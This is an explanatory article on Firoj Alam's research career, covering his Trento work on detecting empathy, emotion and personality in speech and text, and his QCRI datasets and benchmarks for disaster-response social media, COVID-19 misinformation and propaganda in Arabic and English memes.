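# Firoj Alam's research career, from the University of Trento to the Qatar Computing Research Institute

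## Early work in Bangladesh and the Trento doctorate, 2006 to 2016

Firoj Alam is a computer scientist from Bangladesh at the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha. He works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human speech and text. He is best known for building labelled datasets, and running open research contests on them, in disaster response, disinformation and the testing of language models in Arabic.

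Alam earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from BRAC University in Dhaka in 2007 and worked there as a research programmer from 2006 to 2010, according to his Hamad Bin Khalifa University staff page, *Dr. Firoj Alam*. His undergraduate supervisor, Mumit Khan, introduced him to research, and the two worked on speech resources for Bangla. The language has more than 200 million speakers but then had little of the recorded and transcribed speech that speech technology needs. He later went to Italy on a full scholarship, finished a master's degree in human language technology at the University of Trento in 2011, and spent part of that year as an intern at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute also in Trento.

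From 2011 to 2016 Alam was a doctoral researcher in Trento's Signals and Interactive Systems Laboratory, under Giuseppe Riccardi. Morena Danieli, a colleague there, taught him the psychology of emotion. Danieli and Shammur Absar Chowdhury, a fellow doctoral researcher, became his regular co-authors. As part of the EU project SENSEI, he worked with Riccardi, Chowdhury and others on automatically summarising call-centre conversations.

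In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Models for Analyzing Affective Behavior and Personality from Speech and Text*, Alam (2017) similarly tried to get a computer to describe how the speakers in a conversation felt and what they were like, because human experts can listen to less than 1% of what a call centre records. The title page is dated January 2017, but Trento records the thesis under 2016, and his staff page dates the degree to the same year. By then he had moved to Doha.

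### How people label data and score a classifier

An invented example shows most of the method. A phone company wants to find its angry callers, so it cuts 100 short clips from its recordings and has two people each label every clip "angry" or "not angry" independently. The labelled clips are an annotated dataset. The two people agree on 90 clips, labelling 15 "angry" and 75 "not angry".

The listeners agreed on 90% of the clips, but some of that agreement could be chance because most of the clips are calm. If each listener had written "angry" on 20 clips at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Measures of inter-annotator agreement usually correct for chance. One of them, kappa, ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.69.

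The company now uses the clips to train a classifier, a model that assigns each item to a fixed category, and tests it on 100 new clips, 20 of them angry. The classifier flags 25 clips as angry, and 15 of those are. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a classifier that labeled every clip "not angry" would be right for 80 clips without finding any of the angry ones.

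Most of the doctoral work uses a different score, unweighted average recall, which averages the recall for each category and gives every category equal weight. The company's classifier finds 75% of the angry clips and correctly labels 70 of the 80 calm ones (87.5%) "not angry", so it scores about 81%. Always answering "not angry" scores 50%, and guessing scores the same on average. The company would be running a shared task if it released its clips, held back the labels for the test portion and scored other teams' answers.

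### Labelling empathy in real calls

Much of the earlier research on emotion in speech had used actors. Classifiers do well on acted emotion but much worse on real emotion, so the acted recordings made the technology look better than it was. Alam and his colleagues instead used calls to Italian call centres from customers who rang about bills, contracts and faults and did not know about the experiment.

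Two annotators with a background in psycholinguistics labelled 1,894 calls, about 210 hours of talk, from a set of roughly 10,000 recordings. A six-minute call took them 18 minutes on average. They marked only empathy on the agent's channel, and anger, frustration, satisfaction and dissatisfaction on the customer's. They found empathy in 525 calls, some customer emotion in 1,258, and nothing to mark on either side in 515.

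Psychologists define empathy in many ways, but few of their definitions describe something a listener could identify in a phone call. The Trento group chose an observable definition, in which an agent is empathic when, having understood the customer's problem, he or she anticipates solutions or clarifications that can relieve or prevent the customer's unpleasant feelings. In one of Alam's examples, a customer with an overdue bill of 833 euros asks very hesitantly how long there is left to pay. The agent asks why the customer has not requested instalments, continues with *proviamo* ("let's try") and offers to stop the overdue notices. The annotator heard shame in the customer's voice and marked the start of empathy at *proviamo*, where the agent's intonation changed and the agent switched from "I" to "we".

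The procedure followed a model by the psychologist James Gross, in which a situation draws a person's attention, the person appraises it, and the response changes the situation. Annotators listened for the point where a voice shifted and marked the neutral stretch before it and the emotional stretch after it. They were to rely on tone and rhythm more than meaning. For empathy, they marked only the first shift in each call.

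The definition is workable but broad. It covers both feeling what the customer feels and merely understanding the customer's position, so an agent with good training and a warm voice could meet it without feeling anything.

To check the labels, two annotators independently labelled the same 64 calls. They placed the start of empathy at exactly the same point in 31.2% of the segments, and in adjacent segments in 53.1%. Kappa was 0.74, which is high for emotion in speech, but starts within five seconds of each other counted as a match. So the labels are probably more reliable for whether an agent became empathic than for exactly when.

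### Sound, words and word categories

The classifiers worked from three kinds of measurement.

The acoustic features came from openSMILE, a program that measures pitch, loudness, voice quality and the spread of energy across frequencies about 100 times a second. Summary statistics, such as the mean, range and slope of each measurement, turned a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of several thousand numbers.

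The lexical features were counts of single words, pairs and triples. Each count received the weight log(1 + f) × log(N / n), where f is how often the phrase occurs in the call, N is the number of calls and n is the number of calls that contain the phrase. A phrase that appears in every call gets a weight of zero because it is no help in distinguishing between calls.

The psycholinguistic features came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anxiety, certainty or family. Each call had only 89 of these features.

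Features based on words and word categories require a transcript, so the group compared human transcripts with the output of a speech recogniser whose word error rate on test calls was about 32%. To combine the evidence, they tried joining the acoustic and lexical features, discarding the least informative and training one classifier on the rest. They also tried training a separate classifier on each of the three kinds of feature and taking a majority vote.

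### How well the classifiers detected empathy

For the main test they used 905 calls, 302 with empathy and 603 without, and the classifier had to decide whether each call contained any. They tested it on groups of agents who were not in the training data. Guessing scored 49.7% in unweighted average recall, and the classifier scored 61.1% using only sound, which needs no transcript.

| Features | Human transcript | Automatic transcript |
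|---|---|---|
| Words | 63.5% | 62.3% |
| Word categories (LIWC) | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Sound and words in one list | 62.3% | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of three classifiers | 65.1% | 63.9% |

Errors in the automatic transcripts made little difference to the results. With nearly a third of the words wrong, the majority vote scored 1.2 points lower than with human transcripts, well within the variation between rounds of testing (a standard deviation of 4.5 to 6.2 points). This matters more than the top score because no call centre is going to transcribe its calls by hand. Alam reports that the best automatic system beat the baseline by 31% in relative terms, but that figure fits the human transcripts; the automatic ones give about 29%.

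These scores are modest: at 64%, averaged over the two kinds of call, the system gets more than a third wrong. It might be accurate enough to spot patterns across thousands of calls, but it would be a bad way to judge an individual agent.

Labelling separate segments of the agent's speech went better. In a fully automatic test on 526 calls, using sound alone scored 68.1% and the majority vote scored 70.1%, against 49.3% for guessing. The thesis reports a relative gain of 35.7%, but its scores imply about 42%. Only 6% of the segments were empathic, so the group removed some of the neutral ones and generated artificial empathic examples by interpolating between real ones.

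The cues are plausible. Agents spoke with lower pitch and loudness when they were being empathic, and they used more phrases like *vediamo un po'* ("let's see a bit") and *non si preoccupi* ("don't worry"). There is some reason to discount the result, though, because the neutral speech ran from the start of the call to the first empathic moment and so included the greetings and opening questions. The classifier may have partly picked up the difference between the beginning of a call and its middle.

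Alam, Danieli and Riccardi gave a shorter account of this work in *Annotating and Modeling Empathy in Spoken Conversations*.

The customers' emotions were in some ways harder to detect. Classifiers that used the words in automatic transcripts of whole calls scored 76.3% on anger, though from only 118 angry calls, and 65.9% on frustration. Scores for satisfaction and dissatisfaction were near 60%. The classifiers confused these two in particular, apparently because both tend to appear at the end of a call, when even customers who got no help are polite.

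### The affective scene

Danieli, Riccardi and Alam introduced the term "affective scene" for the whole emotional sequence between two speakers, from the event that first stirs an emotion in one of them to the point where they disengage. Describing a scene means identifying who showed emotion first, how the other person responded, and how that response affected the first person's state. A list of emotions leaves out this order, which is often what a manager would want to know.

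In one call, the customer shows frustration from about 239 to 262 seconds. The agent responds with empathy from 272 to 292 seconds and works on the problem, and the customer shows satisfaction at 417 seconds. Without the agent's response, the frustration might have persisted or turned to anger.

In 460 annotated calls, the agent showed emotion first in 213, and 160 of those ended with a satisfied customer. The customer showed emotion first in the other 247, and only 47 of those ended with a satisfied customer. These counts don't establish that early empathy works, because a customer who is already furious when they call will usually show emotion before the agent has a chance to, and probably has a worse problem. A classifier using only the words scored 73.2% at identifying who had shown emotion first, compared with 49.3% for guessing.

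### Personality traits

The second half of Alam's thesis deals with lasting personality traits. It uses the Big Five, the most common model in personality psychology, which describes a person by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers can get the labels by asking people about themselves or by asking observers to rate them. These are different tasks, because a classifier trained on observers' ratings predicts how a person comes across to others rather than how they describe themselves.

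Observers' ratings were easier to predict than self-ratings, as far as such different data can be compared. For 640 clips of French radio news, 11 judges who knew no French rated each speaker from the voice alone. Classifiers that combined sound and words averaged 70.4% over the five traits, and those using sound alone averaged 69.4%, which makes sense because the judges couldn't understand the words. For Facebook posts by 250 users who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves, the best accuracy averaged 61.8%, against 53.3% for guessing.

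The Facebook posts came from a 2013 shared task. Alam and Riccardi also used data from its 2014 successor, which covered 404 YouTube video blogs. A majority vote of five classifiers reached an average F1 score of 65.6%, against an official baseline of 39.0%. With Fabio Celli and other Trento colleagues, Alam also studied some 2,000 Twitter users who shared articles from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. They used personality, writing style and account data to predict whether a user tended to share cheering or upsetting articles, and were right about 62% of the time, where chance was 50%.

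### Limits

The group tried, with little success, to replace the chain of separate programs with a single model that would both segment a call and label the segments. For agents it scored 52.1%, against 49.4% for guessing, and for customers it did slightly worse than guessing. Alam calls this work very early and partly blames the skewed data, since most of any call is neutral. He also points out that nobody knows what the smallest unit of emotion is, whereas speech recognition can build on the phoneme.

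The classifiers also performed poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. When the group trained one on the Italian customers and tested it on German-speaking children talking to a robot dog, it scored 52.1% at telling negative from neutral speech. The reverse gave 52.5%. Alam describes the two-category results as promising, which is hard to justify when chance is 50%, though he accepts that performance drops across datasets and that the models need a way to adapt to new ones. Besides language, the datasets differed in that the children were speaking to a machine, into a better microphone, and at a much higher pitch.

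He also acknowledges that the emotion work used only speech, not faces or gestures, and covered only two-person conversations. In his view, the personality classifiers needed more study before anyone used them.

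## Disaster-response research at the Qatar institute, from 2016

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) is part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which belongs to Qatar Foundation. QCRI lists Arabic language technology, cybersecurity and data analytics among its main research areas. Alam joined QCRI as a research associate in 2016, became a postdoctoral researcher in 2017 and was a scientist there from 2019 to 2024.

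His main partners in the disaster work were Muhammad Imran, who leads the institute's Crisis Computing Team, and Ferda Ofli, who works mostly on images. When Alam arrived, the institute already had AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response) in use, a free platform that collects tweets about an emergency by keyword and sorts them with classifiers that learn from labels people supply. Imran and two co-authors reported in *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016) that the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, had already used it after the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit.

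After an earthquake or flood, relief agencies have two or three days to work out what is broken and who needs help. Field teams are slow, and clouds can hide the ground from satellites. People on the spot post on social media straight away, but their posts are hard to find. For *CrisisMMD*, Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) collected nearly 6.7 million tweets and 321,000 pictures about Hurricane Harvey in 2017, far more than any agency could look through.

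### Filtering the pictures

In *Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing*, Nguyen, Alam and two colleagues (2017) presented a pipeline for filtering and classifying pictures from tweets. It collects tweets that match chosen keywords and downloads the pictures they link to. Two filters then discard irrelevant pictures and duplicates, and a classifier grades the damage shown in the rest.

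Nobody had labelled any pictures as irrelevant, so the group started with pictures that people had marked as showing no damage. They ran these through VGG-16, a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and counted a picture as irrelevant if the network identified a website, suit, menu, television or one of several other common objects. This gave them 3,518 irrelevant pictures. They then fine-tuned VGG-16 (trained it further on examples of one task) to separate these from a similar number of damage pictures. It reached an F1 score of 0.98, but the test was easy, because telling a collapsed house from a screenshot is much simpler than judging whether a picture of an undamaged street is useful to relief workers.

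The duplicate filter computes a perceptual hash, a short code based on what a picture looks like, so a cropped or recoloured copy gets nearly the same code as the original. If two codes differ in ten positions or fewer, the system treats the pictures as duplicates. Together the filters cut a test collection by 62%, from 27,526 pictures to 10,481. The group also simulated a labelling budget of $6,000, at $1 a picture, and found that $1,178 would have been spent on duplicates.

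The damage classifier scored 0.86 on severe damage and 0.91 on little or none, but only 0.23 on mild damage, which made up 8% of the cleaned pictures. Leaving duplicates in inflated the average over the three grades from 0.67 to 0.70, because copies of training pictures were also in the test set. Alam and his colleagues removed near-copies from each of the tweet datasets they built afterwards.

### Text and pictures together

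The pipeline did not use the text of tweets, and public datasets of disaster tweets had labels only for text. CrisisMMD was, as far as the team knew, the first public Twitter dataset with labels for both text and images. It covers seven disasters from 2017: Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, wildfires in California, earthquakes in Mexico and on the Iran–Iraq border, and floods in Sri Lanka. The team started with 14.2 million tweets, kept those in English with an image, removed near-duplicates, and sampled 16,097 tweets containing 18,126 images.

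Paid workers labelled the text and the picture separately, with three workers for each item. They decided whether each one was useful for humanitarian aid and, if so, what it showed: injured or dead people, damaged infrastructure, rescue or donation efforts, and so on. They also graded the severity of the damage in pictures of damaged infrastructure. In most of the disasters, they judged 25% to 35% of the texts not useful. Pictures showed damage more often than the texts mentioned it, and only the picture labels included damaged vehicles.

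Alam and colleagues published the *CrisisMMD* dataset without classifier scores. According to its page on the CrisisNLP site, the first text-and-image baselines came from a 2020 paper by Ofli, Alam and Imran.

### Carrying a classifier from one disaster to the next

Labels from past disasters help only if a classifier trained on them works on the next disaster, which has no labelled data in its first hours. Alam, Shafiq Joty (then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore) and Imran addressed this problem in *Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training and Graph Embeddings* (2018). They used about 11,700 tweets from the 2015 Nepal earthquake and 10,000 from the 2013 Queensland floods, each labelled as relevant or not relevant to the response. They trained the classifier on labelled tweets from one disaster and unlabelled tweets from both, then tested it on the other disaster.

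A neural network turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and three branches of the model use that list. Training minimises the total

L = L_C + λ_g L_G + λ_d L_D

L_C is the error in sorting the old disaster's tweets into relevant and not relevant.

L_G comes from a graph that links each tweet to the ten most similar ones, based on the average of their word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The network has to predict a tweet's neighbours, so it learns to give similar tweets similar numbers, whether or not they are labelled.

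L_D comes from a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts which disaster a tweet came from. Its error enters the total with the sign reversed. Training changes the discriminator's weights to reduce this error and the shared network's weights to increase it, which is why the method is called adversarial. Ideally, this removes from the numbers the information that a tweet is about Nepal while keeping the information that it is useful. The constants λ_g and λ_d set how much each part counts.

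The scores below are F1 in per cent, averaged over the two categories in proportion to their size.

| Training | Nepal to Queensland | Queensland to Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Old disaster's labels only | 59.10 | 53.63 |
| With the discriminator | 60.94 | 57.79 |
| With the graph | 60.54 | 54.79 |
| With both | 65.92 | 59.05 |
| New disaster's own labels | 80.16 | 60.89 |

The full method scored 6.8 points higher than plain transfer in one direction and 5.4 points higher in the other. Alam and colleagues describe gains of 5 to 7 points on top of adversarial training, but their table shows gains of 5.0 and 1.3 over adversarial training alone. For Nepal, the full method came close to the score obtained with the earthquake's own labels, mainly because that score was low. For Queensland, it fell 14 points short of the equivalent score.

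In another experiment, the graph method scored 75.08 with 100 labelled Queensland tweets and some 21,000 unlabelled ones, well above any classifier transferred from Nepal. For Nepal, 100 labels gave only 52.32, and it took 500 to beat the transferred classifier. This suggests that transferring a classifier is most useful before volunteers have labelled their first few hundred tweets, and that for some disasters an hour or two of labelling may make it unnecessary.

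### CrisisBench and HumAID

By 2020 researchers had many disaster datasets, each with its own labels and split between training and test data, so they could not compare results. For *CrisisBench* (2021), Alam, his QCRI colleague Hassan Sajjad and others merged eight of these datasets, including CrisisMMD. The tweets dated from 2010 to 2017. Experts matched the labels by meaning, so that "building damaged" in one dataset became "infrastructure and utilities damage". After removing duplicates, the team had 166,098 tweets labelled for usefulness and 141,533 labelled for type of information.

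Their best classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On English tweets it scored 0.883 for usefulness and 0.872 for type, with each category again weighted by its size. The weighting raises the second figure because 59% of the tweets were "not humanitarian" and easy to recognise. BERT, a similar model, scored 0.927 on those tweets but only 0.462 on missing and found people and 0.327 on response efforts. An older network classified a tweet about 11 children recovered alive from earthquake rubble as donations and volunteering.

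The team had also dropped several categories from the main test, including the vague "other relevant information", which had 44,626 tweets. When they restored these categories and the non-English tweets, RoBERTa's score for classifying tweets by type fell to 0.784. The extra categories are a likelier cause of the drop than language, which is the team's explanation. Only about 5% of the tweets were not in English, and the score for usefulness hardly changed.

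Merging the datasets did help with a problem Alam had seen in Trento, that classifiers did badly on data from sources they weren't trained on. A network trained on CrisisLex, the largest of the eight datasets, scored 0.945 on CrisisLex test tweets but 0.689 on test tweets from CrisisNLP, the second largest. Training on the merged data raised the CrisisNLP score to 0.828.

CrisisBench reused tweets from older collections, and many of those were prayers from people far from the disasters. For *HumAID*, Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) built a new dataset from nearly 25 million tweets about 19 hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires and floods between 2016 and 2019. They tried to keep only tweets from the affected areas. About 98% of tweets had no GPS coordinates, so the filter usually relied on a place tag or on the location in the user's profile, which may be where someone lives rather than where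 they were when they tweeted.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 109,612 of the tweets. They chose from 11 labels, including urgent needs, displaced people, caution and advice, and "don't know". A third of the tweets in each batch had known answers, as a check on the workers. The team kept the 77,196 tweets on which at least two out of three workers agreed. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55.

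RoBERTa scored 0.760 on all the disasters combined, and between 0.686 (Hurricane Dorian) and 0.885 (the 2016 earthquake in Italy) on single ones. These scores are weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on a live stream. Before the labelling, the team used another classifier to discard tweets that looked irrelevant, so only 8% of HumAID is "not humanitarian". The dataset also leaves out tweets whose labels the workers disagreed on.

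### MEDIC

In *Deep Learning Benchmarks and Datasets for Social Media Image Classification* (2020), Firoj Alam, Ofli, Imran, Tanvirul Alam and Umair Qazi also merged several image datasets and removed the duplicates. They set four tasks, which were to classify images by type of disaster, usefulness, type of humanitarian information and severity of damage. They left training a single model on all four tasks for later work.

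MEDIC, from 2021, supplied the data for that. It has 71,198 pictures, according to *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Benchmark and Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net* (2025), and covers earthquakes, fires, floods, hurricanes and landslides, but also includes pictures that show no disaster. The four tasks overlap, since a picture of a house collapsing into floodwater is relevant to all of them. *Multi-Similarity Contrastive Learning* (2023) used MEDIC to compare ways of training a network on several kinds of label together.

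### Use in the field

The best evidence of practical use comes from Hurricane Dorian in 2019. Steve Peterson's volunteer emergency team in Montgomery County, Maryland, normally searched Twitter by hand and copied useful pictures into a shared document for agencies such as FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* (Imran, Qazi and colleagues, 2020), which Alam and Peterson co-wrote, reports on running the picture pipeline for this team. The pipeline downloaded 279,819 pictures, kept 77,580 that were unique and relevant, and flagged 26,386 as showing damage.

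Over 42 hours, 28 volunteers checked 29,136 of the pictures, one volunteer per picture, and could judge all but 1,086. The system's labels matched theirs on 76% of the pictures for whether there was damage, and on 74% for how severe it was.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for the angry phone calls, though Imran and colleagues call these scores reasonable. The volunteers found damage in only 10% of the pictures, so a system that never reported damage would have scored 90%. They confirmed damage in 2,088 (26%) of the 8,042 pictures that the system flagged, and the system missed another 712 pictures that showed damage. Many of the false alarms showed maps of the hurricane's path, rough seas or heaps of rubbish. The system tended to miss floods, dark scenes and aerial views, partly because its training pictures included few floods.

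Even so, it would have saved work. A volunteer who looked only at flagged pictures would have found damage in one of every four instead of one in ten, but would have missed a quarter of the damage. The trial measured agreement with the volunteers, not whether help arrived sooner.

Apart from this trial, the information comes mostly from the institute itself. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's staff page says Alam played a significant part in building tools for humanitarian organisations and helped OCHA streamline its "Education Insecurity efforts". It gives no dates or results for either.

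### What later researchers did with the datasets

The scores from 2017 to 2021 come from an earlier generation of models, but researchers still use the data. *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (2024) tested commercial large language models on CrisisBench without giving them worked examples. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) tested training with few labels on data from ten of HumAID's disasters. *Differential Attention for Multimodal Crisis Event Analysis* (2025) used only the CrisisMMD tweets whose text and picture had the same label, which excludes the more difficult cases.

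Other researchers have added what the datasets lack. A HumAID label applies to a whole tweet, so it can record that a bridge is down but not identify which one. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) addresses this by labelling names within the text. *OPOR-Bench* (2025), which aimed to have models write crisis reports, found the existing datasets inadequate, partly because they contain no news articles, and introduced its own.

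The original method would now be harder to repeat. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended free access for programs that collect tweets, according to *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025). Imran and Ofli have continued without Alam on some newer projects, including DisasterVQA (2026), a set of 1,395 pictures for testing how well vision-language models, which take both images and text, can reason about disaster scenes. Alam's work had begun to shift in 2020, when he and his colleagues started labelling tweets about COVID-19.

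## Disinformation and propaganda detection with Preslav Nakov and others, from 2020

The COVID-19 labelling brought Alam into Tanbih, an existing project that QCRI developed with MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Tanbih is a news aggregator that profiles media outlets by their bias and looks for propaganda techniques in what they publish. A propaganda technique, also called a persuasion technique, is a rhetorical device for swaying an audience, such as loaded language or name-calling. HBKU's *Fighting Disinformation at the Source* quotes two of the project's researchers, Preslav Nakov, then a principal scientist at QCRI, and Giovanni Da San Martino, who also worked at QCRI and had moved to the University of Padova by 2021.

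Nakov and Da San Martino had already organised *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, a shared task on propaganda in news articles, with three others. It was part of a yearly series of contests in language processing. Annotators found 8,981 propaganda passages in 536 articles and sorted them into 14 classes. Alam joined Nakov and Da San Martino for the later work on tweets and memes.

Nakov was still at QCRI in September 2021, but by January 2024 he had moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, where he was a professor and department chair, according to MBZUAI's *Tackling human-written disinformation and machine hallucinations* (2024). The three kept working together. They ran a contest on memes in 2024, studied annotation quality in 2025 and were among the co-authors of a meme-analysis model in 2026.

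Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive or harm, while misinformation need not be intentional. Annotators see only the post, so they can rarely tell the two apart. The annotation questions in the datasets therefore cover things a reader can judge.

### Seven questions about a tweet

Most earlier research on false claims asked only whether a claim was true. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, argued that this missed much of the problem, since posts can also spread panic or racism, and some contain advice that officials ought to see. They wrote seven questions, the first five based on conversations with journalists and fact-checkers and the other two on conversations with a health ministry.

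In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*, Alam, Shaar and colleagues (2020) used the questions to label 15,870 tweets in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and Dutch. The tweets date from January 2020 to March 2021, and the team chose the ones with the most likes and retweets. Three people labelled each tweet, on a platform that volunteers had earlier used for disaster posts.

The table shows the labels for one of the English tweets, which claims that Boris Johnson closed Britain's bars and restaurants only after Emmanuel Macron threatened to shut the border, and that this failure of leadership was causing deaths. The last two columns give F1 scores in per cent on English tweets, weighted by category size, with the answers reduced to yes or no. The baseline always gives the most common answer, and RoBERTa is the language model that did best on the disaster tweets.

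| Question | Label for the tweet | Baseline | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it contain a verifiable factual claim? | Yes | 48.7 | 78.6 |
| 2. Does it appear to contain false information? | Probably not | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| 3. Is it of interest to the public? | Probably | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| 4. Is it harmful to society, a person, a company or a product? | Definitely | 66.7 | 89.0 |
| 5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | Yes, very urgently | 67.7 | 84.4 |
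| 6. Is it harmful to society, and why? | Yes, rumour or conspiracy | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| 7. Should a government entity see it? | Yes, it blames the authorities | 78.3 | 86.1 |

If the answer to the first question is no, annotators skip to question 6. For the second question, they judge only how the tweet looks to them and do not check the facts.

The annotators thought this tweet was probably accurate, yet they also marked it as a rumour and as definitely harmful, apparently because it attacked a government. A health ministry has good reason to want to know about such posts, but a classifier trained on labels like these could also help someone suppress criticism. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the data to moderate posts unfairly, and ask that human moderators be involved.

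About 64% of the tweets contained a verifiable claim. Of those, 13% looked false to the annotators and only 6% needed an urgent check. The paper gives "not urgent" and "no need to check" as the main answers to the fifth question, but in its table the most common answer, at 53%, was that the claim was too trivial to need a professional. An ordinary reader could check such a claim on a site like the World Health Organization's. If that holds for other popular tweets, a filter could save fact-checkers a lot of time.

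Annotators thought that 24% of the Arabic claims looked false, compared with 6% of the English ones, and that a government should see 68% of the Arabic tweets but only 14% of the English ones. Each language had its own tweets and annotators, so there is no way to know how much of these gaps comes from what people posted and how much from how the annotators read the questions.

The team measured agreement by comparing each annotator's labels with the final labels. On the English tweets, kappa averaged 0.75 for the first question and 0.50 for the sixth, where one annotator scored 0.17. This is an easier test than comparing annotators with each other, because each annotator's labels helped decide the final ones.

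RoBERTa was useful for finding harmful tweets and tweets worth checking. It beat the baseline by only 1.1 points at judging whether English tweets looked false, because so few of them did. The Arabic data had more false-looking tweets, and the best model scored 84.0 on the same task, against a baseline of 68.3.

Alam and colleagues also report that FastText, a much simpler method, did surprisingly well. Its most striking scores, about 96 on the fourth question in English, Arabic and Bulgarian, are well above those of the larger models. But they are also within 0.1 points of the baselines for the third question, so the entries in one column of the table may be off by a row.

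The team expected the questions to help each other, since a claim is more worth checking if it looks false, interests the public and could do harm. They trained one model on questions 2 to 5 together, minimising a weighted sum of the four errors:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + λ₄L₄

With the full range of answers, RoBERTa's score rose from 70.0 to 75.8 on whether to check a tweet and from 58.0 to 67.0 on harm, but fell from 82.8 to 67.3 on public interest. Its average over the four questions barely changed. Training on all four languages at once raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

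The group used the data to study disinformation about COVID-19 in Bulgaria and Qatar, and reused part of it in shared tasks.

### Why a meme needs both its words and its picture

More than a third of the tweets made no checkable claim. A post can persuade without one, and memes often do. Dimitar Dimitrov of Sofia University worked with Bin Ali, Alam, Nakov, Da San Martino and others on *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), for which they labelled 950 English memes for 22 propaganda techniques.

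One of the memes calls two Republican politicians traitors and surrounds them with red and a hammer and sickle. The text is name-calling, and the imagery adds transfer, a technique that moves the audience's feelings about one thing, here communism, onto another. A reader needs both the text and the image to identify both techniques.

The team collected the memes from Facebook over three months. Software extracted the words and a person corrected them. Three annotators marked propaganda techniques in the text alone, then met three colleagues to settle the labels. Next, the annotators saw the whole meme with the agreed text labels and added any techniques that depended on the picture. All six discussed every meme, even when the annotators had agreed. They recorded only the techniques and did not decide whether a meme was propaganda, because that would have meant guessing its maker's intent.

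Annotators found some propaganda techniques more than twice as often when they saw the pictures as well as the text. They found 266 smears in the text alone and 602 in the complete memes. The count for "glittering generalities", which attach admired values or symbols to a person or cause, rose from 45 to 112.

The classifiers had to identify every technique in a meme. The table gives two F1 scores in per cent. The first pools all the labels, so common techniques dominate it. The second averages over the techniques, so a rare one counts as much as a common one.

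| Model | All labels pooled | Average over techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Always "smears" | 29.0 | 3.1 |
| Picture only (ResNet-152) | 29.9 | 8.0 |
| Text only (BERT) | 37.7 | 15.6 |
| BERT and ResNet-152 combined | 38.1 | 10.6 |
| VisualBERT | 48.3 | 11.9 |

VisualBERT, which was pretrained on pictures and captions together, had a much better pooled score than the text-only BERT. Simply joining a text model to a picture model gave almost no improvement. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that detecting the techniques requires both text and picture. The annotators' counts support this conclusion, but the classifier results support it less firmly, because BERT had the best average score across techniques. The scores for rare techniques are unreliable, since there were only 200 test memes and some techniques occur fewer than ten times in the whole collection.

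### From English to Arabic

Most propaganda datasets were in English. Alam, Nakov and Da San Martino began working on Arabic in 2022 with Hamdy Mubarak and Wajdi Zaghouani, using a pilot set of 200 labelled tweets. Maram Hasanain, a colleague at QCRI, then became the first author of the main studies of Arabic text.

In *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2024) built the ArPro dataset by labelling 8,000 paragraphs from Arabic newspapers for 23 propaganda techniques and marking the exact words where each technique appeared. They described it as the largest propaganda dataset at the time. They could use it to test whether a model can detect that a paragraph contains propaganda, which techniques it uses, and where they occur.

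In 2024, Hasanain and colleagues tested GPT-4 on propaganda detection. GPT-4 is a large language model, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions and follow instructions. Its performance fell as the task became more detailed. It did far worse than smaller models fine-tuned on ArPro, and it also had trouble locating propaganda techniques in six other languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result still shows that a model can recognise propaganda in general without being able to identify what makes it propaganda.

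GPT-4 was more useful when it worked from human labels. In *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (2023), the same three researchers gave it labels from human annotators with limited expertise and had it decide the final ones. It agreed with experts more closely in this role, and smaller models trained on its labels achieved the best results so far on an Arabic test set. *Council of LLMs*, a 2026 paper by other researchers, similarly found that combining language models with human annotators gave the highest accuracy, while models working alone tended to label text as propaganda when it was not.

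The meme work moved to Arabic too. Alam, Hasnat and colleagues (2024), in *ArMeme*, collected about 6,000 Arabic memes from several social media platforms and labelled them for propaganda. A label alone doesn't help a reader who can't see what is wrong with a post, so the next two projects added reasons:

- Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *PropXplain*, built a dataset of Arabic and English text with an explanation for each label, and trained a model to produce both. It detected propaganda about as well as comparable models that gave no explanation.
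- Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025), in *MemeIntel*, did the same for memes. Their dataset, MemeXplain, covers propaganda in Arabic memes and hate in English ones. By training in several stages, they beat the previous best results by about 3 percentage points on ArMeme and 7 on the English set.

Neither result shows that the explanation is the real reason for the label, because a model can reach its answer one way and write a plausible justification afterwards.

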